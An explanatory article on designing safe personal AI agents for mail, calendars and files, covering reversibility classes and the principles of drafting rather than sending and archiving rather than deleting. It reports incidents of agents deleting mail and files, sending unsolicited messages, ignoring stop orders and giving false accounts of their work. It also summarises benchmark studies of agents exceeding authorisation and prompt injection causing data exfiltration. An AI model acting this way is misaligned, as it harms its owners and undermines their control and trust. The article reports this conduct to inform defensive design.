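# Safe Personal AI Assistants for Email, Calendar and Files: Draft Rather Than Send, Archive Rather Than Delete

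## What is a personal AI assistant with account access, and what are the principles?

A personal AI assistant, or personal agent, is an AI system that acts in a person's accounts through software tools, as well as answering questions. A chatbot only produces text, and the person decides what to do with it. A personal agent with access to a mail account can search the mail, write a reply and send it. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes an agent that plans a business trip from one instruction. It looks up the flight confirmations in the mail, finds the gaps in the calendar, compares transport and writes a schedule. Older voice assistants mostly relied on predefined commands, but a personal agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to work out the steps as it goes.

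Account access also makes mistakes more serious. When a chatbot misunderstands a question, the person can ignore the bad answer, but an agent may have already emailed it to a client. Four design principles are meant to keep such mistakes small: draft rather than send, archive rather than delete, keep data local, and limit what leaves the account.

### The assistants that reached users in 2026

- OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines; MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, lists it among the agents that read email and shop for their users.
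- Gemini Spark is Google's agent for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the web, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* still describes it as experimental.
- Claude's Google Workspace connectors, which Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* documents, let Anthropic's Claude work in the same Google services from an ordinary chat.
- Muse is Meta's agent, which people message in its own app or in WhatsApp; it started in the United States and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), reached Britain in November.
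- Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents inside ChatGPT; Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, covered their launch on 29 September, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026) reported their European start in December.
- Claude Duet is Anthropic's separate agent app, which Anthropic (2026) opened on 21 October as a research preview; CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States.

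The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* also lists Grok Bot, Microsoft's Autopilot and Instinct, and cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* announces a free roll-out of similar task handling to "hundreds of millions of people" in six countries. So the typical owner of such an agent is no longer a programmer who understands permission screens.

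### One request, step by step

When an owner asks the assistant to "clear my inbox and answer anything urgent", the program around the model first assembles a text containing the maker's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, and the owner's request. From this text, the model produces a tool call, a short structured output that names one operation and its details, such as a search for all messages in the inbox. The model cannot access Gmail directly, so the program passes the call to a connector, software that gives an assistant a fixed list of operations in a service. The connector then runs the search with the access the owner has granted.

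Gmail returns, for example, the senders and subjects of forty messages, and the program adds them to the end of the text the model has received so far. The model runs again and produces the next call, perhaps to open the third message. It is from the landlord, who wants an answer by tonight, so the next call creates a reply. The fourth message is a newsletter, and another call archives it. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer to the owner ("I archived 31 messages and answered two") instead of another call. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. Each call depends on all the text before it, including the text of the emails. The loop can therefore handle requests its makers never thought of, but they also can't list everything it might do.

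The request also leaves a lot unspecified. "Clear" could mean archive or delete. Whether the landlord's message is urgent depends on things that aren't in the message, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic admits Duet can misjudge urgency.

The operations a connector offers limit what can go wrong through it. For Gmail, Anthropic lists searching, reading, drafting, sending, replying, forwarding and labelling, but not deleting messages. Claude can, however, delete calendar events and move Drive files to the trash. Sending is a recent addition. According to 9to5Google, Claude's Gmail connector previously could not send email, so its users did not need a "draft rather than send" rule.

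A web browser loosens this limit, because it has no short list of operations. When Spark works in the owner's Chrome browser, it can access the same sites as the owner, including those where the owner is already signed in. Duet has its own cloud browser for websites without a connector, as ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) explains. Makers can and do restrict what an agent does in a browser, but they have to add those restrictions to a general-purpose tool.

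### Access, working text and other people's instructions

Delegated access is permission for the assistant to act in an account with some or all of the owner's powers. It usually starts on a consent screen. With Google, for example, the owner signs in, sees what the outside program would be allowed to do, and agrees. Each line on that screen corresponds to a scope, which is a named permission such as reading or sending mail. The program then receives an access token, a digital key that works within those scopes until it expires or the owner revokes it. Shivam points out that an attacker who obtains the token could also get into the connected account.

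Scopes are coarse. A scope for sending covers messages to anyone and can't be limited to "only my sister" or "only after I've read it". Makers therefore add approval prompts, which let the owner allow or refuse a proposed action before it happens. For example, Google's consent screen for Claude includes sending, but Claude by default still asks before each email unless the owner has switched on Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of these prompts. An owner can also give a standing permission, a single approval that covers later actions of the same kind. Standing permissions are tempting because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions.

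A model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The window can hold forty short messages but not ten years of mail. Many agents deal with this through context compaction, in which the program replaces older text with a summary when the total grows too long. The summary may omit something important, such as the owner's opening instruction, "don't delete anything until I say so," and the model then continues without it. One OpenClaw user gave this explanation for why her agent deleted mail from her inbox.

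The same design makes prompt injection possible. The owner's request and the contents of the emails both reach the model as text, and the model can obey a sentence in an email as though the owner had written it. Anyone who knows the owner's address can get text to the model by sending an email, and the model may receive instructions that a human reader cannot see. Google warns users that a planted instruction could make Spark send their emails to an outside service without their knowledge, or post private details from their documents on a public website. The transfer of private data to someone the owner did not intend to receive it is called exfiltration.

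### The four principles

"Draft rather than send" means that the assistant writes an email, such as a reply to the owner's landlord, and leaves it in the drafts folder for the owner to read and send. Sending an email is a disclosure, which means it gives information to someone who did not have it, and a disclosure cannot be undone. If the email was wrong, the owner can send a correction, but the landlord has still read the first version. The correction is a form of compensation, a later action that reduces the harm of an earlier one without restoring the earlier state.

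An assistant that archives a newsletter rather than deleting it takes the message out of the inbox but keeps it in the account, where a search will find it. Putting a message in the trash marks it for later removal, and the owner cannot restore a message that has been permanently deleted. Archiving is reversible, meaning that the owner or the assistant can bring back the earlier state without anyone else's help. The same preference applies to files, where an assistant can edit a copy or move a document to another folder before it overwrites or removes anything.

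Keeping data local, in the strict sense, means leaving mail and files on the owner's own devices and processing them there. Most of the products of 2026 don't do this. Muse, dots and Duet each work on a computer in the cloud, and Anthropic stores what Claude's connectors retrieve on its own servers. Google argues for a looser version, in which people whose mail and photos are already with Google can use its assistant without sending them to another company. That reduces the number of companies that hold the data, but doesn't move any of it to the owner's devices.

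The last principle is to limit external transmission, which means restricting whom the assistant may write to, which websites it may give the owner's details to, and what it may attach. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. An assistant still has to share some details, such as a name for a restaurant booking, and Google tells Spark's users that it may pass their contact details, files and preferences to the sites it uses for a task.

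Owners can also apply the principles themselves by telling the assistant to follow them. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends the instruction "Draft my emails, but don't send them", along with one to ask before deleting files or cancelling services. The same article warns that a privacy instruction does not restrict access. The instruction is only text in the context window, and the operations remain available whether or not the model follows it.

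OpenAI has built one such restriction into the product. A dot can look through connected sources for useful updates without being asked. According to OpenAI's description of that mode, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the research tools can read and save private notes, but they cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. The owner's settings, which OpenAI calls Custom Rules, can't lift the restriction.

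The four principles all aim to limit the damage from errors, because nobody can rule errors out, even with a good assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant handles 99 in 100 messages correctly and that its errors are independent. Over 300 messages, it would make three mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the principles reduce the harm from each one that remains. The owner can search for three wrongly archived messages but may be unable to recover three wrongly deleted ones, and a single email sent with the wrong attachment can be worse than a hundred misfiled newsletters.

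The obvious alternative, supervision, works only while people are watching. It covers less and less of the time, because people buy these assistants to stop watching their inboxes. Google calls supervision the most important protection for Spark users, but it also tells them that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

### Three sources of error

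An error in the inbox example can come from the model, the owner or an attacker. The model may mistake the landlord's deadline for next month's, or pick the wrong Anna from the contacts, even though the request was clear and none of the emails was deceptive. The owner may type "clear my inbox" but mean "archive the newsletters", and the assistant may correctly carry out the literal request, which is the wrong task. An attacker can cause an error by putting instructions in a message that the model then follows.

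OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, divides the risks somewhat differently. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) grouped being misled by a third party with misunderstanding the user, treated execution errors separately, and proposed to reduce their impact by "controlling side effects", which is close to the idea behind the four principles. After further versions, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the reorganised version with the one before it and reports that manipulation by third parties now has its own category, alongside the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or developers. He also regrets that controlling side effects has become a principle that users can override. The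 category of harmful instructions fits a personal inbox poorly, because owners rarely want to damage their own mail and are far more likely to be vague or in a hurry.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Asking the owner "archive or delete?" resolves an unclear request but does little when the model is confidently wrong about which Anna the owner meant. Approval prompts can catch the wrong Anna, but they are a weaker check on a careless instruction, because the owner is approving their own request. Archiving helps in both cases, because the owner can restore the messages after discovering the mistake.

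The calculation above does not apply to attacks. A model's ordinary mistakes are more or less random and mostly affect unimportant mail, whereas an attacker chooses the target and can reuse wording that worked once on every other user of the same assistant. Archiving rather than deleting also does nothing to stop an attacker from copying the owner's bank statements. Protection against that has to come from drafting messages rather than sending them and from limits on where data can go.

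## What has gone wrong when assistants acted on real accounts?

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her personal inbox she could archive or delete. The agent began clearing out the inbox instead, and she could not stop it from her phone. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post about the accident had drawn close to 10 million views by early March.

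### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes replies in which she said this success had made her overconfident and called the accident a "rookie mistake". Before the accident, though, she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files.

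Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail in some of Yue's other accounts when she added her personal inbox. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and its contents triggered compaction. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

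A screenshot of Yue's chat shows that the agent then ran one command after another, including one commented "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", which spared only the messages it had listed to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, at 6:02 and, in capitals, at 6:03, but the commands kept coming. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. She didn't explain in her posts why the orders to stop failed. Killing the processes ends the agent's loop, whereas a chat message only adds text that the model may not act on.

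Compaction would explain the missing instruction, but not quite why the agent acted instead of asking. Yue said she hadn't figured that part out and wondered whether she had overlooked a "be proactive" line. Another possibility is that the summary kept the archiving job from her other accounts but dropped the exception for the new inbox, in which case the model could reasonably have treated the new inbox as more of the same work. This is a guess, and only the agent's full log could confirm it.

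Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply is weak evidence about whether compaction had removed the instruction, because Yue's question restated it and the model could agree that it existed whether or not the summary had preserved it. The agent added that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get approval and then act, but that rule is only text, like the original instruction.

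Reports of the damage vary widely. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and Windows Central reports "hundreds". Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference audience that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* treats the event as a near-miss. The agent's own estimate was that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds". That estimate combines trashed messages with archived ones, which were never in danger, and it comes from the agent's description of its own work rather than from a log.

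Yue wrote that the agent was "deleting" her mail, but the command in her screenshot and the agent's apology both use the word "trash". This suggests that she could have restored the messages for a time. Neither her quoted posts nor the press accounts mention whether she did, so headlines about lost emails go beyond the evidence.

### When a deletion becomes a loss

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a message in which Claude reported that it had deleted his final autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes "by accident" and had not restored them. It had found one wrong page reference and edited nothing.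 Claude asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, and he did.

This was arguably a worse mistake than the one in Yue's inbox, because renumbering pages, unlike sorting mail, doesn't require deleting anything, and Baude had written these files himself. It was still only a nuisance, because Dropbox still had a copy and he learned from Claude's message what was missing while he could still get it back.

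Other people could not undo the damage. The same article mentions an agent that reportedly deleted the entire edit of a television show weeks before its release, so the show could not air. Keeping a copy does not help once a message has been sent. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. The agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts.

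We can't tell from a few press stories which of these endings is typical. The largest collection of cases is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report a program's faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

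The researchers then classified 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of a working attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated damage. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers refined the definitions as they reviewed its output.

In the 207 reports of harm or a working attack, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in 17%. Telling an agent not to delete anything doesn't protect against overwriting, because the agent can save placeholder text over a finished document without issuing a delete command.

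Among the reports where the researchers could determine the outcome, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair, including 23% that were total losses and 17% that were partial. Another 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took substantial effort. Recovery often depended on having an earlier copy. The easy repairs include cases where the user had version control, software that keeps old versions of a project's files and can restore one with a single command. The total losses include personal data without a backup, and the partial losses include work that a programmer had not yet saved to version control.

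Claude's message to Baude was unusual compared with these reports. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results or steps for recovering the files. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, while 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware. The cases where users remained unaware come from security researchers, who typically describe the silent theft of passwords or keys.

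The 83% probably flatters the agents' owners. Someone who never notices that a file is missing doesn't write a bug report about it.

### Ignored and forgotten instructions

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports, and often found several in the same one. The program around the model was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105. In most of those 105, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval.

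The model's most common failure, in 130 reports, was doing something other than what the user meant. Sometimes it pursued a different goal, as when an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Sometimes it understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Agents also made technical errors. One tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory on many systems.

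In 56 reports, the agent didn't follow the user's explicit instruction. The researchers found that the model ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and that in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context window during a long session, which is how Yue explains her own accident. The counts add up to more than 56, so ten reports must involve both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that is no longer in its context window.

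It can be hard to tell the two apart from the outside. One agent in the study said it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. That explanation deserves the same suspicion as OpenClaw's "Yes, I remember". The model is producing a plausible answer to an angry question, and it may have no record of why it chose the earlier command.

Only 21 of the 290 reports involved a model following instructions that an attacker had planted in a file, web page or other material.

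How much of this applies to personal assistants is debatable. Five products used mainly for programming (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot) account for 255 of the 290 reports. Coding agents run commands directly on the user's machine, where a deletion usually bypasses the trash. OpenClaw also runs commands, but Claude's Gmail connector cannot delete messages. On the other hand, programmers are more likely than most people to use version control.

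The reports are not a random sample either. People post about disasters and seldom about a file they restored in a minute, which would make 40% too high as an estimate for all accidents. The reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed, which would make it too low. The researchers were also proposing a remedy, a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, though this doesn't make the reports less real. The biggest gap is that nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the study shows what accidents look like but not how often they happen.

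### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Counting failures requires a test that records every run, including the successful ones. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built such a test, called AuthorizationBench. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as completing the task, and one or more actions outside the instruction. They then created 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The tasks cover areas from office work and personal life to finance and healthcare.

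In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Although it completes the task, the agent exceeds its authority, because permission to consult a forum does not include permission to post on it.

The agents worked in a simulated environment with invented data. The researchers designed each task so that the agent could take the unauthorised action but could also finish without it. A simulated user answered questions and refused unauthorised proposals, but never volunteered a warning. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had taken any of the listed actions. A human annotator checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 97.

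The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before acting. They ran each in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls. Each of the 24 configurations attempted 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%.

| Model | Runs beyond authority | Lowest and highest configuration | Tasks completed |
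|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15.4% | 10.5% to 19.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 17.9% | 15.7% to 21.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.6% | 16.8% to 21.3% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 23.7% | 19.2% to 26.6% | 94.8% |

Being good at the task didn't keep an agent within its authority. GLM 5.3 completed about as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped about 50% more often. More reasoning made little difference overall, as agents overstepped at a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 got worse.

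In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious instruction from a third party and the other an ordinary complication. Surprisingly, agents overstepped more often with the ordinary complication, in 23.5% of runs compared with 17.6%. One of the benchmark's ordinary complications is a collection of material so large that the agent loses track of a limit it encountered early on, which is similar to what Yue described.

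Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though the researchers caution that they haven't shown that asking causes the improvement. The questions also often came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked its first question after its first unauthorised action.

The 19.2% rate at which agents exceeded their authority in Zhang and colleagues' test is useful for comparing models under pressure, but it doesn't predict how often an agent would do so in somebody's Gmail account. Zhang and colleagues read too much into the number when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They designed every task around a pressure that might lead an agent to overstep, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained a malicious instruction,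 surely a far higher share than in an ordinary inbox. They also left out the external restrictions that products use to block such actions, because they wanted to see how the agents behaved without them. Other features of the test could make the rate too low. The judge looked only for the actions on each task's list, and the runs lasted about five minutes, so failures that develop over a long session had little chance to appear. The test also didn't include OpenClaw.

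An agent can also overstep without causing a loss. The paper opens with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent only for suggestions. The agent archives some threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Nothing important is gone, but the agent has made a decision that she had kept for herself. In the benchmark, 36.6% of the runs in which agents overstepped came from tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. In 91 matched pairs, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action was harmful (17.9% and 20.8%, a difference that could be chance). An owner therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful when an action could do harm.

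An agent that succeeds once can still fail the next time. The researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. These repeats used identical tasks, whereas Yue's agent went from a small test inbox to a real one too large for its context window.

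## Which actions can be undone, and by whom?

William Baude could restore his lecture notes, but Chris Boyd could not take back the messages his agent had sent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They set three requirements for exact restoration, in which the earlier state comes back in full:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy saved before the change.
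- Whoever wants to undo the change already has the power to write the earlier state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Undoing an assistant's actions can require a record of them. Suppose an assistant archives 31 messages by mistake. All 31 are still in the account, but they are mixed in with thousands that the owner archived years ago. A log of the assistant's actions would show which 31 to move back. Without one, the owner can find any message she remembers but can't restore the inbox exactly.

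Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi judge each action from the position of one party, the principal, and ask what that party is allowed to do and which recovery tools it has. If Claude had no way to reach Dropbox's deleted files, Baude could reverse its deletion of his notes but Claude could not. An assistant that can undo its own mistake can do so as soon as it notices the mistake, but an owner may not find out until weeks later, when the recoverable copy may be gone.

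### Compensation and severity

When the original state cannot be restored exactly, a compensating action may still limit the harm, but some harm often remains. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

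Even a successful compensating action can't undo what other people have already done in response to the original action. Trofimov and Novikov call this "phantom compensation" and give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. A landlord who is mistakenly sent a notice to quit may promise the flat to someone else before the correction arrives.

Compensation also requires knowing what happened. If an agent pays an invoice and gets no confirmation, a second payment may be a duplicate, and a refund may return money that never left the account. Similarly, if an agent can't confirm that an email went out, resending it may produce a duplicate, and a correction may refer to a message the recipient never got.

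Actions that are reversible one by one may not be reversible together. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, one branch of an agent's work reserves a meeting room and a second branch sends invitations that name it. The agent then drops the first branch and releases the room. This fully undoes the reservation, but the guests still have invitations to that room. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks the steps it can't reverse, to avoid giving users a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

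How severe an action's consequences are is separate from whether it can be undone. An owner who finds an archived court summons a week after the hearing can restore the message but has still missed the hearing. Permanently deleting an advertisement is irreversible but harmless. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't offer reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or for limiting what an agent may do.

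### Earlier research on undoing and side effects

The idea of compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction split into steps, each paired with a compensating step that makes up for it. If the transaction fails partway through, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this idea to AI agents and count an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when it would take too many resources.

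AI researchers began studying reversibility in planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions in a formally described world. An action is reversible in this sense if some further sequence of actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers turned this yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree. Before a tool call, the paper's own system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and rejects the call if its reversibility falls below a threshold.

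Waghmare and Sufi also cite two studies of agents that learn by trial and error. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to return to their starting point, which kept them out of states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised agents for side effects, measured by how much an action reduced the range of states the agent could still reach. The penalty is larger for breaking a vase than for moving it.

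An agent in a simulated room can undo its changes by putting everything back. Waghmare and Sufi treat disclosure separately in their scheme because it can't be undone.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act without asking |
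| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded state that nobody outside has seen changed | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask each time |
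| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing suffices, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act autonomously |

Under the R4 policy, an owner can still explicitly order such an action. The classes assume that a call works as requested, so they don't cover faulty tools. An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an action that the classifying program doesn't recognise gets R4.

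Whoever runs the agent can lower an action's class for a documented reason. For example, a program that saves a copy of a private file before each edit can treat the edit as R1. If the copy fails, the edit goes back to its original class. The operator cannot lower the class of a disclosure for any reason.

For mail and calendars, it matters a lot whether an action's purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. If it is, the action is R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. If a notification merely accompanies another change, Waghmare and Sufi ignore the notification and ask whether someone can undo the change.

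### Fifteen ordinary actions

Waghmare and Sufi don't discuss mail or calendar tools, but their criteria apply to them fairly well. In the table's last column, "paper" means that the class follows directly from a rule they state for that kind of effect. "Applied" means that the class comes from applying their criteria to a case they don't discuss, and they might disagree with it.

| Action | Class | Reason | Basis |
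|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search mail | R0 | Reading changes nothing, although the assistant now has text it could pass on | Paper |
| Label a message | R1 | The assistant can remove the label, and only the owner sees it | Applied |
| Archive a message | R1 | The message can return to the inbox if a record shows what moved | Applied |
| Write a new draft | R1 | Deleting the draft restores the mailbox, and the recipient has seen nothing | Applied |
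| Put a message in the trash | R1, later R4 | The owner can take it out until the service removes it | Applied |
| Permanently delete a message | R4 | The owner has no copy left to restore | Paper |
| Send an email | R4 | The recipient has the content, whatever happens to the sender's copy | Paper |
| Forward an email | R4 | A new person gets the content, often including other people's words | Paper |
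| Delete a private event | R1 with a copy, R4 without | The assistant can recreate the event from a copy, and no guest is involved | Applied |
| Invite guests to an event | R4 | The invitation is meant to tell the guests something | Applied |
| Cancel an event with guests | R3 | The guests have to agree to come again and may have filled the time | Applied |
| Move a file between private folders | R1 | The assistant can move it back if it knows the old location | Applied |
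| Overwrite a private file | R1 with a saved version, R4 without | The saved version can replace the new text | Paper |
| Put a private file in the trash | R1, later R4 | The owner can restore it until the service removes it | Applied |
| Share a file | R4 | A change of access alone is R3, but the purpose is to let someone read the contents | Applied |

Two of the four design principles replace an R4 action with an R1 action. The assistant drafts an email instead of sending it, and archives items instead of permanently deleting them. Moving an item to the trash is also an R1 action at first, but unlike an archived item, a trashed one can be restored only for a limited time.

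The rows on inviting guests and cancelling events are the least certain. Inviting guests could be R2 if the invitation is treated as a side effect of creating the event, because the owner can cancel the event and apologise. Cancelling an event could be R4, since the cancellation notice is a message to outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

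Waghmare and Sufi gave draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, which are connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they considered more than half irreversible.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft class for only 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He and the draft agreed well at the extremes, on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. They agreed on only one of the 31 tools in R1. Sufi moved 15 of the others to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

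The review was weak too, so this doesn't mean half the draft classes were wrong. Sufi is one of the two authors, and for 139 of his 148 ratings, he approved batches of classes proposed by an AI system. At least one proposal was mistaken because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to write to a file. The researchers had proposed a study with three raters but didn't carry it out.

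Still, the result is a problem for the scheme, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change. That should matter less in a private mailbox than in a shared code project, so the R1 rows in the table may be more reliable than the review suggests, but nobody has tested this with mail tools.

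### When an undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments are more convincing than their ratings. In one set, they saved a copy of a small text file, applied an agent's edit and, in some runs, added a colleague's edit afterwards. They then compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- A snapshot restore puts the whole saved copy back.
- A guarded restore does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.
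- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's change.

When nobody had edited the file after the agent, all three methods restored the original text. When the colleague had changed a different paragraph, the snapshot restore erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test file. The guarded restore left the file unchanged, including the agent's mistake. Only the three-way merge removed the mistake and kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the snapshot restore again erased the colleague's work, and the other two methods left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

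The experiments used only four versions of one short file, but the small sample hardly matters for the main result, because replacing a whole file with an earlier version always removes whatever anyone has added since. The lost work could be the owner's as well as a colleague's. If an assistant damages one page of a report on Monday and the owner writes ten more before noticing on Thursday, going back to Monday's version erases three days of her work. The experiments don't cover people editing at the same time, as they do in a shared online document.

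The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Removing the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a check that only compared the two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

In one test with Git, a version control program, a contributor saved a change after the agent did. The undo command, which goes back one step, then removed the contributor's entry from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. In another Git test, the documented undo failed to restore the markers of an unfinished merge, which contradicted the researchers' R1 label for that tool.

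Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor (one with formatting buttons) was lost in all three. Whether closing a tab can be undone therefore depends on the browser and the website, which is a problem for assistants that work through a browser. The tests didn't include editors that save drafts on a server.

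### Safety labels on tools

Connectors can already carry labels about the risk of each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project added four of them to the standard in March 2025:

- "Read-only" means that the tool changes nothing.
- "Destructive" means that its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding something.
- "Idempotent" means that repeating the same call is safe.
- "Open-world" means that the tool deals with things outside a closed system.

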